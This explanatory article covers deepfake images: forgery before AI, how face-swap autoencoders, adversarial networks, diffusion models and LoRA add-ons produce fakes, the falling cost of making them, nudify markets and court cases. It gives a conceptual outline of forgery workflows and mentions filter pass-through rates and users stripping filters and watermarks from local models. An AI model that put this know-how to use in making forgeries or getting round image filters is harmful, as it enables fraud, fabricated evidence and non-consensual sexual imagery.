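# Deepfake images: how they are made, how they spread, who believes them, and what courts do with them

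## What is a deepfake, and how were photographs faked before?

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that depicts something that did not happen. People forged photographs long before AI, first with scissors, paint and combined negatives, and later with editing software. Courts and newsrooms now worry about forgeries made with AI software, which takes far less skill and effort to use.

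In a recent rental dispute in Hubei, China, the plaintiff's representative used an AI image generator to make photographs and submitted them as evidence. The judge noticed the generator's visible marks on the pictures and rejected them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025). This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summaries are written by AI.

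A synthetic image is any image that AI generated wholly or partly, whether or not anyone meant to deceive with it. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* mentions that in January 2026 President Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself holding an American flag in Greenland. That picture is synthetic, but whether it is also a deepfake depends on whether it could pass for a photograph.

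A cheapfake is an image or video made misleading without AI, by cropping, slowing, retouching or falsely captioning it. Paris and Donovan coined the term, as two words, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) to argue that successful deception had never required advanced technology. The photographs that Soviet authorities retouched under Stalin to falsify the past are cheapfakes in this sense.

Researchers often define "deepfake" more narrowly. Paris and Donovan define it as a video in which machine learning has blended or generated human faces and bodies. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of experiments on whether people can spot fakes, limits the term to media that alter a person's likeness to resemble somebody else. Neither definition covers a fake picture of a medicine bottle or a dented car, though such pictures do turn up in court.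 The narrow definitions also shape the evidence. Of the 30 research records in the review, 22 used video with sound and only three used still pictures of faces.

### Four kinds of forged image

The main kinds differ in how much of the picture came from a camera.

A wholly generated image shows a scene that never happened. *Deepfakes in Court* (Dalal, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the user types a description and a system such as OpenAI's DALL-E or Microsoft's Bing Image Creator returns a picture. There is no original to compare it with, so anyone who doubts the picture has to look for outside facts that contradict it.

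A face swap keeps a real photograph or video and replaces one person's face with another's. Somoray and colleagues list it alongside four other kinds of face manipulation. Morphing blends two or more faces. Lip-syncing fits mouth movements to new speech, so it applies only to video. Retouching alters features such as eye colour, and synthesis produces the face of a person who does not exist. They left retouching and synthesis out of their review because they saw less potential for malice. That choice suits a study of impersonation, but a small alteration may be enough for a forger who wants to change what a photograph shows.

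Such an alteration is a local edit, which changes one part of a real photograph and leaves the rest. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* uses its title for slightly altered AI images, made without their subjects' consent, that spread on the social network X, and calls them much harder to spot than earlier fakes. The street, the clothes and the bystanders are all real, so a viewer who checks them finds nothing wrong. But a local edit has a weakness that a wholly generated scene lacks, because the unedited photograph may still exist.

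The easiest method is to put a false caption on a genuine photograph, for example by presenting a picture of one riot as a picture of another. Software that looks for signs of AI won't find any because the image is unaltered, so exposing the false caption requires tracing where and when the photograph first appeared.

These categories overlap. Somoray and colleagues, for example, count changing a person's expression from angry to sad as a type of face swap, while a picture editor would call it retouching.

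### Forgery in the darkroom and on the desktop

Photographers began manipulating pictures very soon after photography was invented, as PBS noted in an interview with the curator Mia Fineman. Her exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York gathered about 200 altered photographs from the 1840s to the 1990s. Antiques and the Arts describes the two basic darkroom methods. Multiple exposure puts two or more pictures on a single negative, and combination printing makes one print from parts of several negatives. *Faking It* (Fineman, 2012) adds photomontage, composite portraits, overpainting, hand colouring and retouching.

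Many faked photographs were not meant to fool anyone, and did not. An unknown American made a portrait of a two-headed man in about 1855, and fake decapitations were a popular joke. Other photographers faked images to work around the limits of their equipment. Gustave Le Gray, for example, made a seascape by joining the sky from one exposure to the sea from another.

According to The Art Newspaper's *The ways to tinker with the truth*, press photographers altered their work to get it published, and Horace Nicholls duplicated figures in a 1906 picture of a Derby Day crowd to make it livelier. The Metropolitan Museum of Art says later artists borrowed techniques such as spirit photography and news-photo retouching. Fineman concludes that the saying "the camera does not lie" is one of photography's great fictions.

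People faked photographs before AI, but convincing forgeries were hard to make. In Art Blart's *Faking It*, a reviewer who had made multiple exposures under an enlarger recalls how difficult it was to expose the print correctly. The work took hours, and a mistake meant starting again with fresh paper. To put a man in a room he had never entered, a forger also needed an existing photograph of him from the right angle, in matching light and at a usable size.

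The labour involved suggests that such forgeries were rare, but an exhibition is a selection and does not show how common they were. The labour was also a smaller obstacle for some people than for others. Stalin's officials had retouchers, time and the state's archives, none of which were available to a tenant quarrelling with a landlord.

Editing software made photographs easier to fake. Time Out's *Faking It*, a review of the exhibition, contrasts darkroom manipulation, an obscure art practised behind closed doors, with Photoshop, in which any amateur can rearrange a picture. That is fair for removing a blemish, but moving a person convincingly into another scene still took practice, because the editor had to match shadows and edges by hand. It also required a suitable photograph of the person. Generative models, AI systems that produce new images resembling the ones they trained on, can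 create whatever the available photographs lack.

### The word "deepfake"

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017 and combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". It comes from the username of a member of the discussion site Reddit, "deepfakes", who posted pornographic videos in which he had put the faces of celebrities on the bodies of porn performers. A writer at 404 Media remembers first seeing one that year, with the face of the actor Gal Gadot, and calls it shockingly realistic for the time.

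Deepfakes spread from one hobbyist to many within weeks. The summary of *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* dates the first widely known amateur face swaps to November 2017. By December a reporter had traced the man and published the first in-depth article about him, and by mid-January 2018 Reddit users had built FakeApp, a program that ran the algorithm for people who could not set it up themselves, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. Reddit later banned the forum where they gathered. Meanwhile, journalists and the public began using "deepfake" for a much larger class of AI-made media, so the word now includes still pictures of objects.

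The word "deepfake" now has a wider meaning, but according to 404 Media, deepfakes are still used mainly for their original purpose, harassing and degrading women.

### Believing a fake, rejecting a real image

A viewer can misjudge a picture by believing a fake or by rejecting a real image. Dalal and colleagues, a group of lawyers, judges and computer scientists, write that a court may make the same two errors, treating fabricated evidence as genuine or genuine evidence as fake.

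In 2025 a family court in Kentucky mistook a fake picture for a real one, according to *Deepfake Photos Admitted* (Berman, 2026). A mother testified in a dispute over time with the children that she had taken one of them to an urgent care centre, and the court admitted her picture of a prescription bottle as evidence. The father then asked the centre and the pharmacy for their records of the visit, and neither had any. The mother's lawyer conceded that her testimony and documents were false or altered, and the judge sentenced her to 45 days in jail for contempt. An appeal court upheld the sentence in May 2026. The father had alleged that the picture was altered or AI-made, but the passages Berman quotes don't show which. The missing records exposed the fake, and they would have exposed a cheapfake equally well.

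The second error can be an honest mistake, or it can happen because someone caught in a genuine photograph calls it fake. The advantage that person gains is known as the liar's dividend. Maura Grossman, one of Dalal's co-authors, expects courts to encounter such false claims before they encounter deepfakes, according to Thomson Reuters.

A measure that reduces one kind of error, believing fakes or rejecting real pictures, can increase the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fakes. She spots 60 of the fakes and wrongly calls 20% of the real pictures fake, so she believes 40 fakes and rejects 180 real pictures, making 220 errors. A warning that fakes are everywhere then makes her more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from real pictures. She now spots 80 fakes but rejects 40% of the real pictures, so she believes 20 fakes and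 rejects 360 real pictures, making 380 errors.

Psychologists separate the two things at work here. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a viewer tells fakes from real images. It is the difference between two shares, the share of fakes she calls fake and the share of real images she calls fake, after converting each to units of standard deviation on a normal curve:

d′ = z(fakes called fake) − z(real images called fake)

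The viewer's sensitivity is z(0.60) − z(0.20), or about 1.1, before the warning and z(0.80) − z(0.40), also about 1.1, after it. Only her response bias has changed: she is now readier to answer "fake" whatever the picture shows.

Whether the extra suspicion was worthwhile depends on how many of the pictures are fake and how much harm each kind of error does. If 500 of the 1,000 pictures were fake, she would make 300 errors with or without the warning. Wrongly rejecting a real photograph of a crime may do more harm than believing a trivial fake picture of a politician.

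Courts face the same tradeoff when they decide how much proof to require for authentication, the step at which a party shows that an item is what the party says it is. In United States federal courts, the party ordinarily need only show that the item is more likely than not to be genuine. A stricter rule would keep out more fakes, but also some genuine phone pictures whose owners cannot afford an expert.

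Reducing both errors at once requires telling real pictures from fake ones more accurately. Training viewers might help, though Somoray and colleagues found that attempts to improve people's detection had mixed results. Outside evidence might also help. The Kentucky father's inquiry exposed a false picture, but it could also have confirmed a real one, because a real visit would probably have left a record.

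### One photograph, from an arrest to a court file

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest inside a church where a local immigration official served as a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X, in which Levy Armstrong's face is neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was now sobbing, with a caption that called her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

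It was a small, local edit. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it was unclear how the image was made but that AI was likely. The edit did not require a photograph of Levy Armstrong crying, which a retoucher in an earlier decade would have had to find or paint.

Many X users said that the picture looked manipulated. Unusually, the original was already public, so they could compare the two at a glance. Google's AI tools put a hidden mark, called SynthID, in the images they produce. When reporters ran the crying picture through Google's checker, it identified an edit by Google's AI, but a later test classified the same picture as authentic. Google did not explain the discrepancy, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).

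The White House did not defend the picture as accurate. A spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, called it a meme and promised more of them. Farid objected that posts like this make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares, which would include its genuine photographs.

The picture then entered the court record when Levy Armstrong's lawyers cited the post as a sign of the government's bad faith in a motion to lift the conditions of her release. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes the motion at length. Her lawyers also noted that the edit had darkened her face, a detail that most of the discussion had missed.

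Lawyers disagreed about how much the post would matter. Levy Armstrong's attorney said it prejudiced the potential jury pool. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer outside the case, told The Intercept that some people might read the tears as guilt, and that he would use the picture to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby, another outside defence lawyer, expected no dismissal or meaningful sanction from a judge. The case was still running in November 2026, when Burris reported a new defence filing in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*. By then the argument had turned to whether the indictment had misquoted what Levy Armstrong said in the church.

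## How does software make an image of something that never happened?

If AI put the tears on Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, the software could generate them because it was trained on a vast number of other pictures, some of which presumably showed people crying.

The software that makes deepfakes is a neural network, a program that turns one list of numbers into another. A digital picture is such a list, with three numbers for the red, green and blue of each pixel. The network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it does with the list. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the output comes close to what the programmers want. Autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models, the methods behind most deepfakes so far, differ mainly in the task that programmers set during training, but also in how much work they leave to the forger.

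### Swapping faces with an autoencoder

People first swapped faces by hand in programs such as Photoshop, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the techniques. The Reddit user "deepfakes" later swapped them with an autoencoder, which he published.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training compares the rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the networks do best when the code records what changes from picture to picture and the decoder's weights store what stays the same.

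A face swap needs one encoder and two decoders. Suppose a forger wants to put Anna's face on Ben's body. Software cuts the faces out of many frames of both people. The encoder and Anna's decoder train on Anna's faces, while the same encoder and Ben's decoder train on Ben's. The forger then takes a frame of Ben, runs it through the encoder, and sends the code to Anna's decoder:

swapped face = Anna's decoder(encoder(Ben's face))

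The output is Anna's face with Ben's expression, at the angle of Ben's head. Finally, the program blends this face into the original frame.

The swap works because the same encoder processes both people's faces. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) gives the usual explanation, which it calls heuristic: the encoder extracts expression and pose, and each decoder adds its own person's features. With two separate encoders, Anna's decoder might turn the numbers for Ben's open mouth into something quite different.

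With an autoencoder, the forger no longer had to fit one face to another frame by frame. In some versions, including the programs that *OGAN* (2020) describes, the decoders also produced a mask marking which pixels belong to the face. Training one model still took several days on expensive graphics processors, according to the same paper. The forger had to train again for each new pair of people, as *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) notes, and typically needed thousands of frames of each. That helps explain why the early victims were film actors, whose faces are available from every angle.

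Programmers soon packaged the steps into software. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) presented what they called the dominant face-swapping program of the time in *DeepFaceLab*. It let users change any stage of the process without writing much code. But a face swap still needed a picture of a real scene to put the face in.

### Training a generator against a discriminator

An autoencoder trained on pixel differences tends to produce blurry images. Suppose a strand of hair is equally likely to lie to the left or the right, so that a given pixel should be either 0 or 1. If training penalises the square of the error, always predicting 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 0.5. The penalty is therefore lowest for a grey smear, which matches neither possible position of the hair.

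Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a different training task in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, outputs the probability that a given picture came from the collection of real ones. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator to raise its output for real pictures and lower it for generated ones, and the second adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's output for the generator's own pictures. Real pictures don't contain smears, so the discriminator learns to give smeared pictures a low probability, and the generator learns to avoid making them.

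In theory, if both networks had unlimited capacity, training would end when the generated pictures had the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gave every picture a one-half probability of being real. In practice, programmers can only approximate this by making small adjustments to each network in turn, and the process is unstable. The generator may settle on a few kinds of picture that score well and produce little else.

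Adversarial training also removed the need to train a model for each victim. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2024) describes a typical face-swapping system. A pretrained face-recognition network converts a picture of Anna into a list of numbers that represents her identity. Another encoder extracts the pose, expression and setting from a picture of Ben. The generator combines the two. Its training uses the discriminator's score and two penalties, one for departing from Ben's picture and one for producing a face whose identity numbers differ from Anna's.

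Face recognition is useful here because its output stays nearly the same for one person across different photographs. The system doesn't have to be trained on Anna's face in particular, so one picture of her may be enough. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) describes methods that swap any two faces without retraining, and lists FaceApp, Reface and ZAO as commercial apps that let people without technical knowledge swap faces. Forgers using these tools no longer had to collect thousands of frames and train a model themselves.

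### Making a picture out of noise

Adversarial networks did best when every training picture showed much the same thing, such as a centred face. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Jonathan Ho and colleagues published the design that made diffusion models practical. A year later, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reported that diffusion models had overtaken adversarial networks for pictures of many different things.

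A diffusion model trains by repairing pictures that the programmers have deliberately spoiled. The software takes a photograph, picks a noise level at random, and mixes in that much random speckle. The network receives the spoiled picture and the noise level, and predicts the speckle. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the software moves on to another photograph. The objective is:

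L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖² ]

Here x₀ is the original photograph and ε is the random noise, one random number for each number in the picture. The step t says how far the spoiling has gone, and ᾱₜ is the share of the original that survives at that step, close to 1 at the start and close to 0 at the end. The expression inside the inner brackets, before the comma, is the spoiled picture. The network's prediction of the noise is ε̂, and θ is the weights that produce it. The double bars with the small 2 mean that the software squares the error at every pixel and adds up the squares. E is the average over many photographs, steps and samples of noise, and L is the score, which training makes as small as possible.

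In an invented example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, the noise is −0.4 and ᾱₜ is 0.25. The noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about −0.05. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, the squared error is 0.01. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimated brightness of 0.43. A perfect noise prediction would give 0.6, so a network that predicts noise well also predicts the clean picture well. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) gives the general proof.

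To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, with no photograph underneath. The network predicts the noise, and the software removes a small part of it and repeats this, often dozens of times. It cannot remove all the noise in one step, because when only 1% of the original survives, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise changes the brightness by about 1, half the entire scale. Early steps therefore settle little more than the rough layout, and later ones fill in edges and texture. Ho and colleagues' formula suits this task because it drops the multipliers that a stricter derivation attaches to each noise level. That shifts emphasis from nearly clean pictures, which are easy to repair, to noisy ones.

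Programmers train the network on pictures with captions, so it learns to use the text as well as the pixels to predict the noise. Given the prompt "a dented car bumper in a supermarket car park at dusk", it removes noise until a picture of that scene remains. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, many systems predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions.

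The same process can edit part of a photograph. The software fills only the chosen area with noise, and the untouched pixels around it guide the prediction. In the training photographs, shadows usually fell away from the light and skin took on the colour of the room, so the new part tends to follow the same patterns. The forger no longer has to match light and edges by hand.

The newest generators may not use diffusion. Some researchers have turned to autoregressive models, which predict each piece of a picture from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. According to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, OpenAI declined to say what kind of model Images 2.0 was. Google says Gemini 3.1 Flash Image builds on Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that handles both text and pictures, but publishes little else about its design.

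### Giving a general model one particular face

A general image model can make a picture of a lawyer crying, but it cannot depict a particular lawyer unless her face was common in its training pictures. To depict a private person, someone has to give the model pictures of that person's face.

One way is to freeze the general model's weights and train an add-on, a much smaller set of numbers that corrects them. In the most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million weights. Two thin tables, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, hold only 16,000 numbers in total, but multiplying them gives a correction for each of the million weights.

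A few photographs are enough to train the add-on because the general model can already produce faces in profile, in rain or under office lighting. The add-on only has to learn how this face differs from others. With too much training on so few pictures, the model starts to copy the photographs themselves, including their backgrounds. The forger therefore doesn't need to collect footage or train a full model, but does have to judge when to stop training. The method also requires access to the general model's weights, which open-weight models provide.

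Reference images remove the need for even that much training. The user attaches photographs to the prompt, and the network processes them alongside the words without changing its weights. Google's general model accepts up to 14 images in a prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*. The face-recognition step in adversarial swapping already did something similar for faces, but a general model can also carry over a jacket, a dog or a living room.

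Image generators struggled for years to preserve a likeness. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), a reporter who tested Images 2.5 before its release found that it preserved the look of people and pets much better than its predecessor. Someone forging a picture of a neighbour now needs a photograph of the neighbour and a one-sentence request that gets past OpenAI's filters.

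### Why the old giveaways faded

For several years, articles about spotting fakes told readers to look at hands, teeth, lettering, reflections and blinking. Each of these signs resulted from how particular models worked.

Faces in early face-swap videos rarely blinked. Forgers trained the software largely on photographs from the web, where people seldom have their eyes shut, so the decoder had almost no closed eyes to learn from. Adding footage with blinks fixed this. Teeth merged into a white strip because early autoencoders drew faces at only 64 or 128 pixels across and averaged away the gaps. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* reports that one group of researchers found that ordinary measures of image error captured the eye region poorly, and added a separate penalty for getting the direction of gaze wrong.

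Garbled lettering came from how diffusion models add up error over the whole picture. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, founder of the company Lesan AI, explained to TechCrunch in 2024 that writing is a tiny part of an image, so the generator learns the patterns that cover more of the pixels. If a shop sign fills 1% of a picture, getting it wrong adds very little to the total error, but even a small mistake may make a letter unrecognizable. Hands had much the same problem because they are small, they fold, and their fingers look alike. A sixth finger adds little pixel error because it looks like a finger, and the error formula has no term for the number of fingers.

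Reflections are harder to generate because a face in a mirror has to be consistent with the face elsewhere in the picture, and a model trained on flat pictures has no explicit map of the room.

Companies reduced these faults with larger networks, sharper and better-captioned training pictures, and training aimed at specific failures. Publishing a reliable giveaway also gives developers something to fix. Adversarial training does this automatically, because the discriminator's score penalises any difference it can detect. For *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), thirteen production professionals compared leading models for Everypixel, a company with its own image-making service. Broken anatomy, gibberish text and miscounted objects had become less common among the best models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, although a direct comparison showed no statistically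 clear advantage. The professionals were choosing pictures for commercial use, so the ranking reflects quality and is little evidence of whether they could tell which pictures were real.

The old signs still have some value when they appear. A hand with six fingers remains good evidence of a fake, perhaps from an older model, but a normal hand is very little evidence that an image is real.

### What the leading generators could do in late 2026

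By the end of 2026 developers were advertising control over edits as much as realism. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published in September, OpenAI promised more natural lighting, more recognisable subjects from reference photographs, and edits that change only what the user asks for. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November. It added short animations, and OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people and products stay consistent from one edit to the next.

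Google also updated its image editor in November with Nano Banana 2.1, which brought more realistic pictures and fewer unrequested changes, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026). On 8 December it launched Nano Banana 3, which it calls its most precise image model in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026). Users can edit single objects and separate layers, and can enlarge pictures to 8K, nearly 8,000 pixels across, according to *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026).

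Other developers make similar claims. Kling AI (2026), a Chinese company, says that its Image 4.0 generates pictures that look like unedited camera photographs, directly at 8K, and can render up to 2,000 characters of text per image. It also says that the people in its group portraits now differ in face, build and age, whereas generators had tended to make everyone look identical. Ideogram advertises that its 4.6 model can edit part of a picture repeatedly without changing the rest. These are sales claims, but they describe the abilities that a local forgery needs.

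Video is harder to generate than a still image because details such as a face, a shadow and a coat button must stay consistent from frame to frame. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* reports that Google's Gemini Omni Flash ranked first for video generation on Video Arena, a public leaderboard. The ranking does not show how often the model's clips would pass for real footage.

Developers acknowledge specific faults in their image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a February document about the model also sold as Nano Banana 2, lists poor small text, occasional confusion between left and right, weak reasoning about three-dimensional space, and people who don't always match their reference photographs. The model's product page adds trouble with small faces and fine details, and unnatural results when a user turns day into night or blends several pictures.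 According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, OpenAI acknowledged that Images 2.0 had trouble with hidden, angled or reversed surfaces and with dense textures such as sand. Both companies have since released newer models, so some of these faults may be gone.

OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that the model's added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes if there were no safeguards. The company checks the prompt, any pictures the user supplies, and the finished image. It tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, including sexual, violent and political ones. On the more precise of its two new models, about 1.1% of the prompts produced a forbidden image that passed the checks, compared with 1.6% for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. A request for a picture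 of a dented bumper or a bottle of pills looks innocent unless the user explains what it is for.

A forger can also work around the remaining faults by making several pictures and keeping the best. If, hypothetically, only one picture in four had no visible mistakes, ten attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one clean picture. Google's and Kling AI's new tools can each produce ten at a time. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a model that cannot handle a curved mirror will probably get it wrong all ten times. The forger also has to notice a mistake to reject the picture.

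## What does a convincing fake cost now, and who can make one?

Making ten pictures and keeping the best is practical only if each attempt is cheap. In 2019 one attempt could take two weeks and cost hundreds of dollars, but by late 2026 it took minutes and cost cents. The lower price doesn't fully explain who makes fakes, though, because misleading pictures could always be made cheaply.

### One fake in 2019, 2024 and 2026

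In December 2019 Timothy B. Lee, a reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica, described making a face-swap video himself, according to the Daily Dot. He combined Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, with the *Star Trek* android Data, so that Data seemed to testify before Congress.

Lee cut hours of video down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, and face-swapping software turned those minutes into thousands of pictures. He deleted the poor ones, which left 4,822 faces. The software then trained for a week on a rented computer with four graphics processors. The rental cost $552. The Daily Dot called the result far from convincing, but it was Lee's first attempt, and the best forgers of the time did much better.

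By 2024 a forger with the right computer could train a small add-on (a LoRA) at home that lets an open-weight image model generate one particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many makers of such add-ons reported using as few as 20 photographs. One tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These are best-case figures. Some of the most popular add-ons had used about 200 photographs, few home computers had that much graphics memory, and the 15 minutes excludes installing the software and learning to use it.

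By late 2026 a user could attach a photograph to a request and have a company's computers edit it. ChatGPT's image tool was free up to a usage limit, or came with a $20-a-month subscription, according to WaveSpeed, a company that writes about the cost of AI image models.

| | 2019: face swap on a rented computer | 2024: open-weight model at home | Late 2026: commercial image tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
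| Money | $552 | A few cents of electricity, plus a costly graphics card | Free within limits, or about 22 cents a picture |
| Time | Two weeks | 15 minutes of training, plus setup | Minutes |
| Photographs | 4,822 faces of two people | 20 to 200 | One or a few |
| Skill | Running a rented server, sorting frames | Installing software, following a tutorial | Writing a request |
| Result | An unconvincing video | Still pictures, often realistic | Still pictures, often realistic |

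Lee spent $552 on one trained model, so the cost per picture depends on how many he made with it. For 100 stills, the cost would be $5.52 each, and all of them would show the same two people.

Suppose a forger's home computer draws 500 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fifteen minutes of training uses 0.125 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 2 cents. Making 100 pictures at 20 seconds each adds about 4 cents, for a total of about 6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per picture. If the forger had to buy a graphics card for the job, at an assumed $1,600, the cost would rise to about $16 per picture.

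According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, the price page for its September 2026 model, programmers pay $30 per million tokens, the units in which OpenAI measures a picture. Pictures that the user supplies cost $8 per million. The page gives no price per picture, but if a high-quality picture took 7,000 tokens and the attached photograph 1,500, the cost would be:

7,000 × $30/1,000,000 + 1,500 × $8/1,000,000 = $0.21 + $0.012 ≈ $0.22

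Ten attempts at a picture would cost $2.22, or about 22 cents each, which is close to the 19 cents that OpenAI quoted for a high-quality square picture from an earlier model. *ServImage* (2026), a test of image generators on commercial work, lists prices for 16 models, and 14 of them cost 4.2 cents or less per picture.

On these assumptions, someone who already owned the graphics card could make pictures more cheaply in 2024 than through OpenAI in 2026. But by 2026 a forger no longer needed the card, most of the photographs, or the skill to set up the software.

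Just before that, making a deepfake still took considerable skill. In a 2023 study, *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, 39 people with advanced computer skills tried to make a video of a person speaking a set sentence, using any tool they liked. Only 23.1% produced a complete fake with sound. In a second experiment, 29 people used tools chosen for them, and 58.6% made the person appear to say the sentence. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed, but much of the difficulty seems to have been finding the right program, a step that consumer apps remove.

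### Where people get the tools

The image tools inside chatbots take the least skill to use, and their developers usually check requests. Phone apps can be just as simple. Some send the user's photograph to another company's model, so the user may not know which model made the picture. Paid websites offer the same service in a browser. Running an open-weight model at home takes more equipment and patience, but nobody checks the requests.

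A person with none of these can pay someone else to make the fake. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* counted 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a well-known freelancing site, and 82.8% of them offered features that enable deepfakes. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some sold custom-trained add-ons, so a buyer could pay for the work Lee did himself.

### Who the shared add-ons depict

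Forgers don't always need to train an add-on, because others have already published thousands. Hawkins and colleagues studied these add-ons on two websites where developers share models. On one, popular with hobbyists, they collected the public record of every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that such models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people.

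They found 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model that was easier to adapt. By December, users were uploading nearly 2,400 new ones each month. The models came from 2,804 users, about half of whom had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

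The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 reasonably popular models from both sites, all variants of Flux or of Stable Diffusion, an older family of open-weight models. About 2,080 were made to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult content and 13 internet personalities, while the other two covered groups.

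The study doesn't show how many fakes people made. A downloaded model may produce thousands of pictures or none, and for ethical reasons the researchers didn't generate any themselves. They also relied on uploaders' tags and couldn't see models that people kept private.

That last gap probably hides most victims who are not famous. Thousands of strangers may be interested in an add-on for a film star, but perhaps only one person is interested in one for a schoolteacher, and that person has no reason to publish it. However, Hawkins and colleagues found an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers among the "celebrities".

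### The market for sexual deepfakes

The best-documented market for fakes of private people is in "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 such websites in August 2024. A picture cost 64 cents on average and as little as 6 cents, and some sites returned it in about 15 seconds. None of the 20 checked whether the person in the photograph had agreed, and 19 explicitly focused on women's bodies. Some paid users up to half the revenue from customers they referred.

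Gibson and colleagues compare the 64 cents with an average of $87.50 for a video commissioned on a deepfake forum that has since closed. Part of the gap comes from comparing a still picture with a video. The $87.50 was already less than Lee's computer rental, so people with money and no skill could buy a fake before the websites made fakes cheap.

A larger survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 websites with a combined total of over 40 million unique visitors a month. Most offered a few free pictures and then charged, starting at about $1 each. Only two of the 163 sites open to British visitors checked that users were adults. Many displayed the logos of ordinary payment companies but often sent the money through cryptocurrency firms, which makes the payments harder to cut off. The survey covered only sites found through ordinary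 search engines, so it leaves out private channels. Someone who visited three sites may also have been counted three times.

Phone apps reached more people. In January 2026 the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualised images of women. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These totals are harder to interpret because they include general photo editors and face-swap apps, which many people downloaded for other reasons.

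The Tech Transparency Project's April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, tested apps that the Apple and Google stores' own search returned, using AI-made photographs of women who don't exist. It found that 18 of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google apps could undress a woman or show her scantily clad. Of the nudify apps, 31 were rated suitable for minors. Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue repeated its own searches in June and no longer found such apps in either store. Apple has since banned apps that make intimate images without consent, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a blog post from a face-recognition company.

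### What developers can control

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can check both requests and finished pictures, as OpenAI does. It can also limit how many pictures an account makes, close the account, watermark the output, and change its filters when it finds a gap.

These controls depend on the request passing through the company's computers. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, so the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. Any filter supplied with the model is software the user controls, and Hawkins and colleagues note that local users may be able to remove watermarks too. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall copies people already have.

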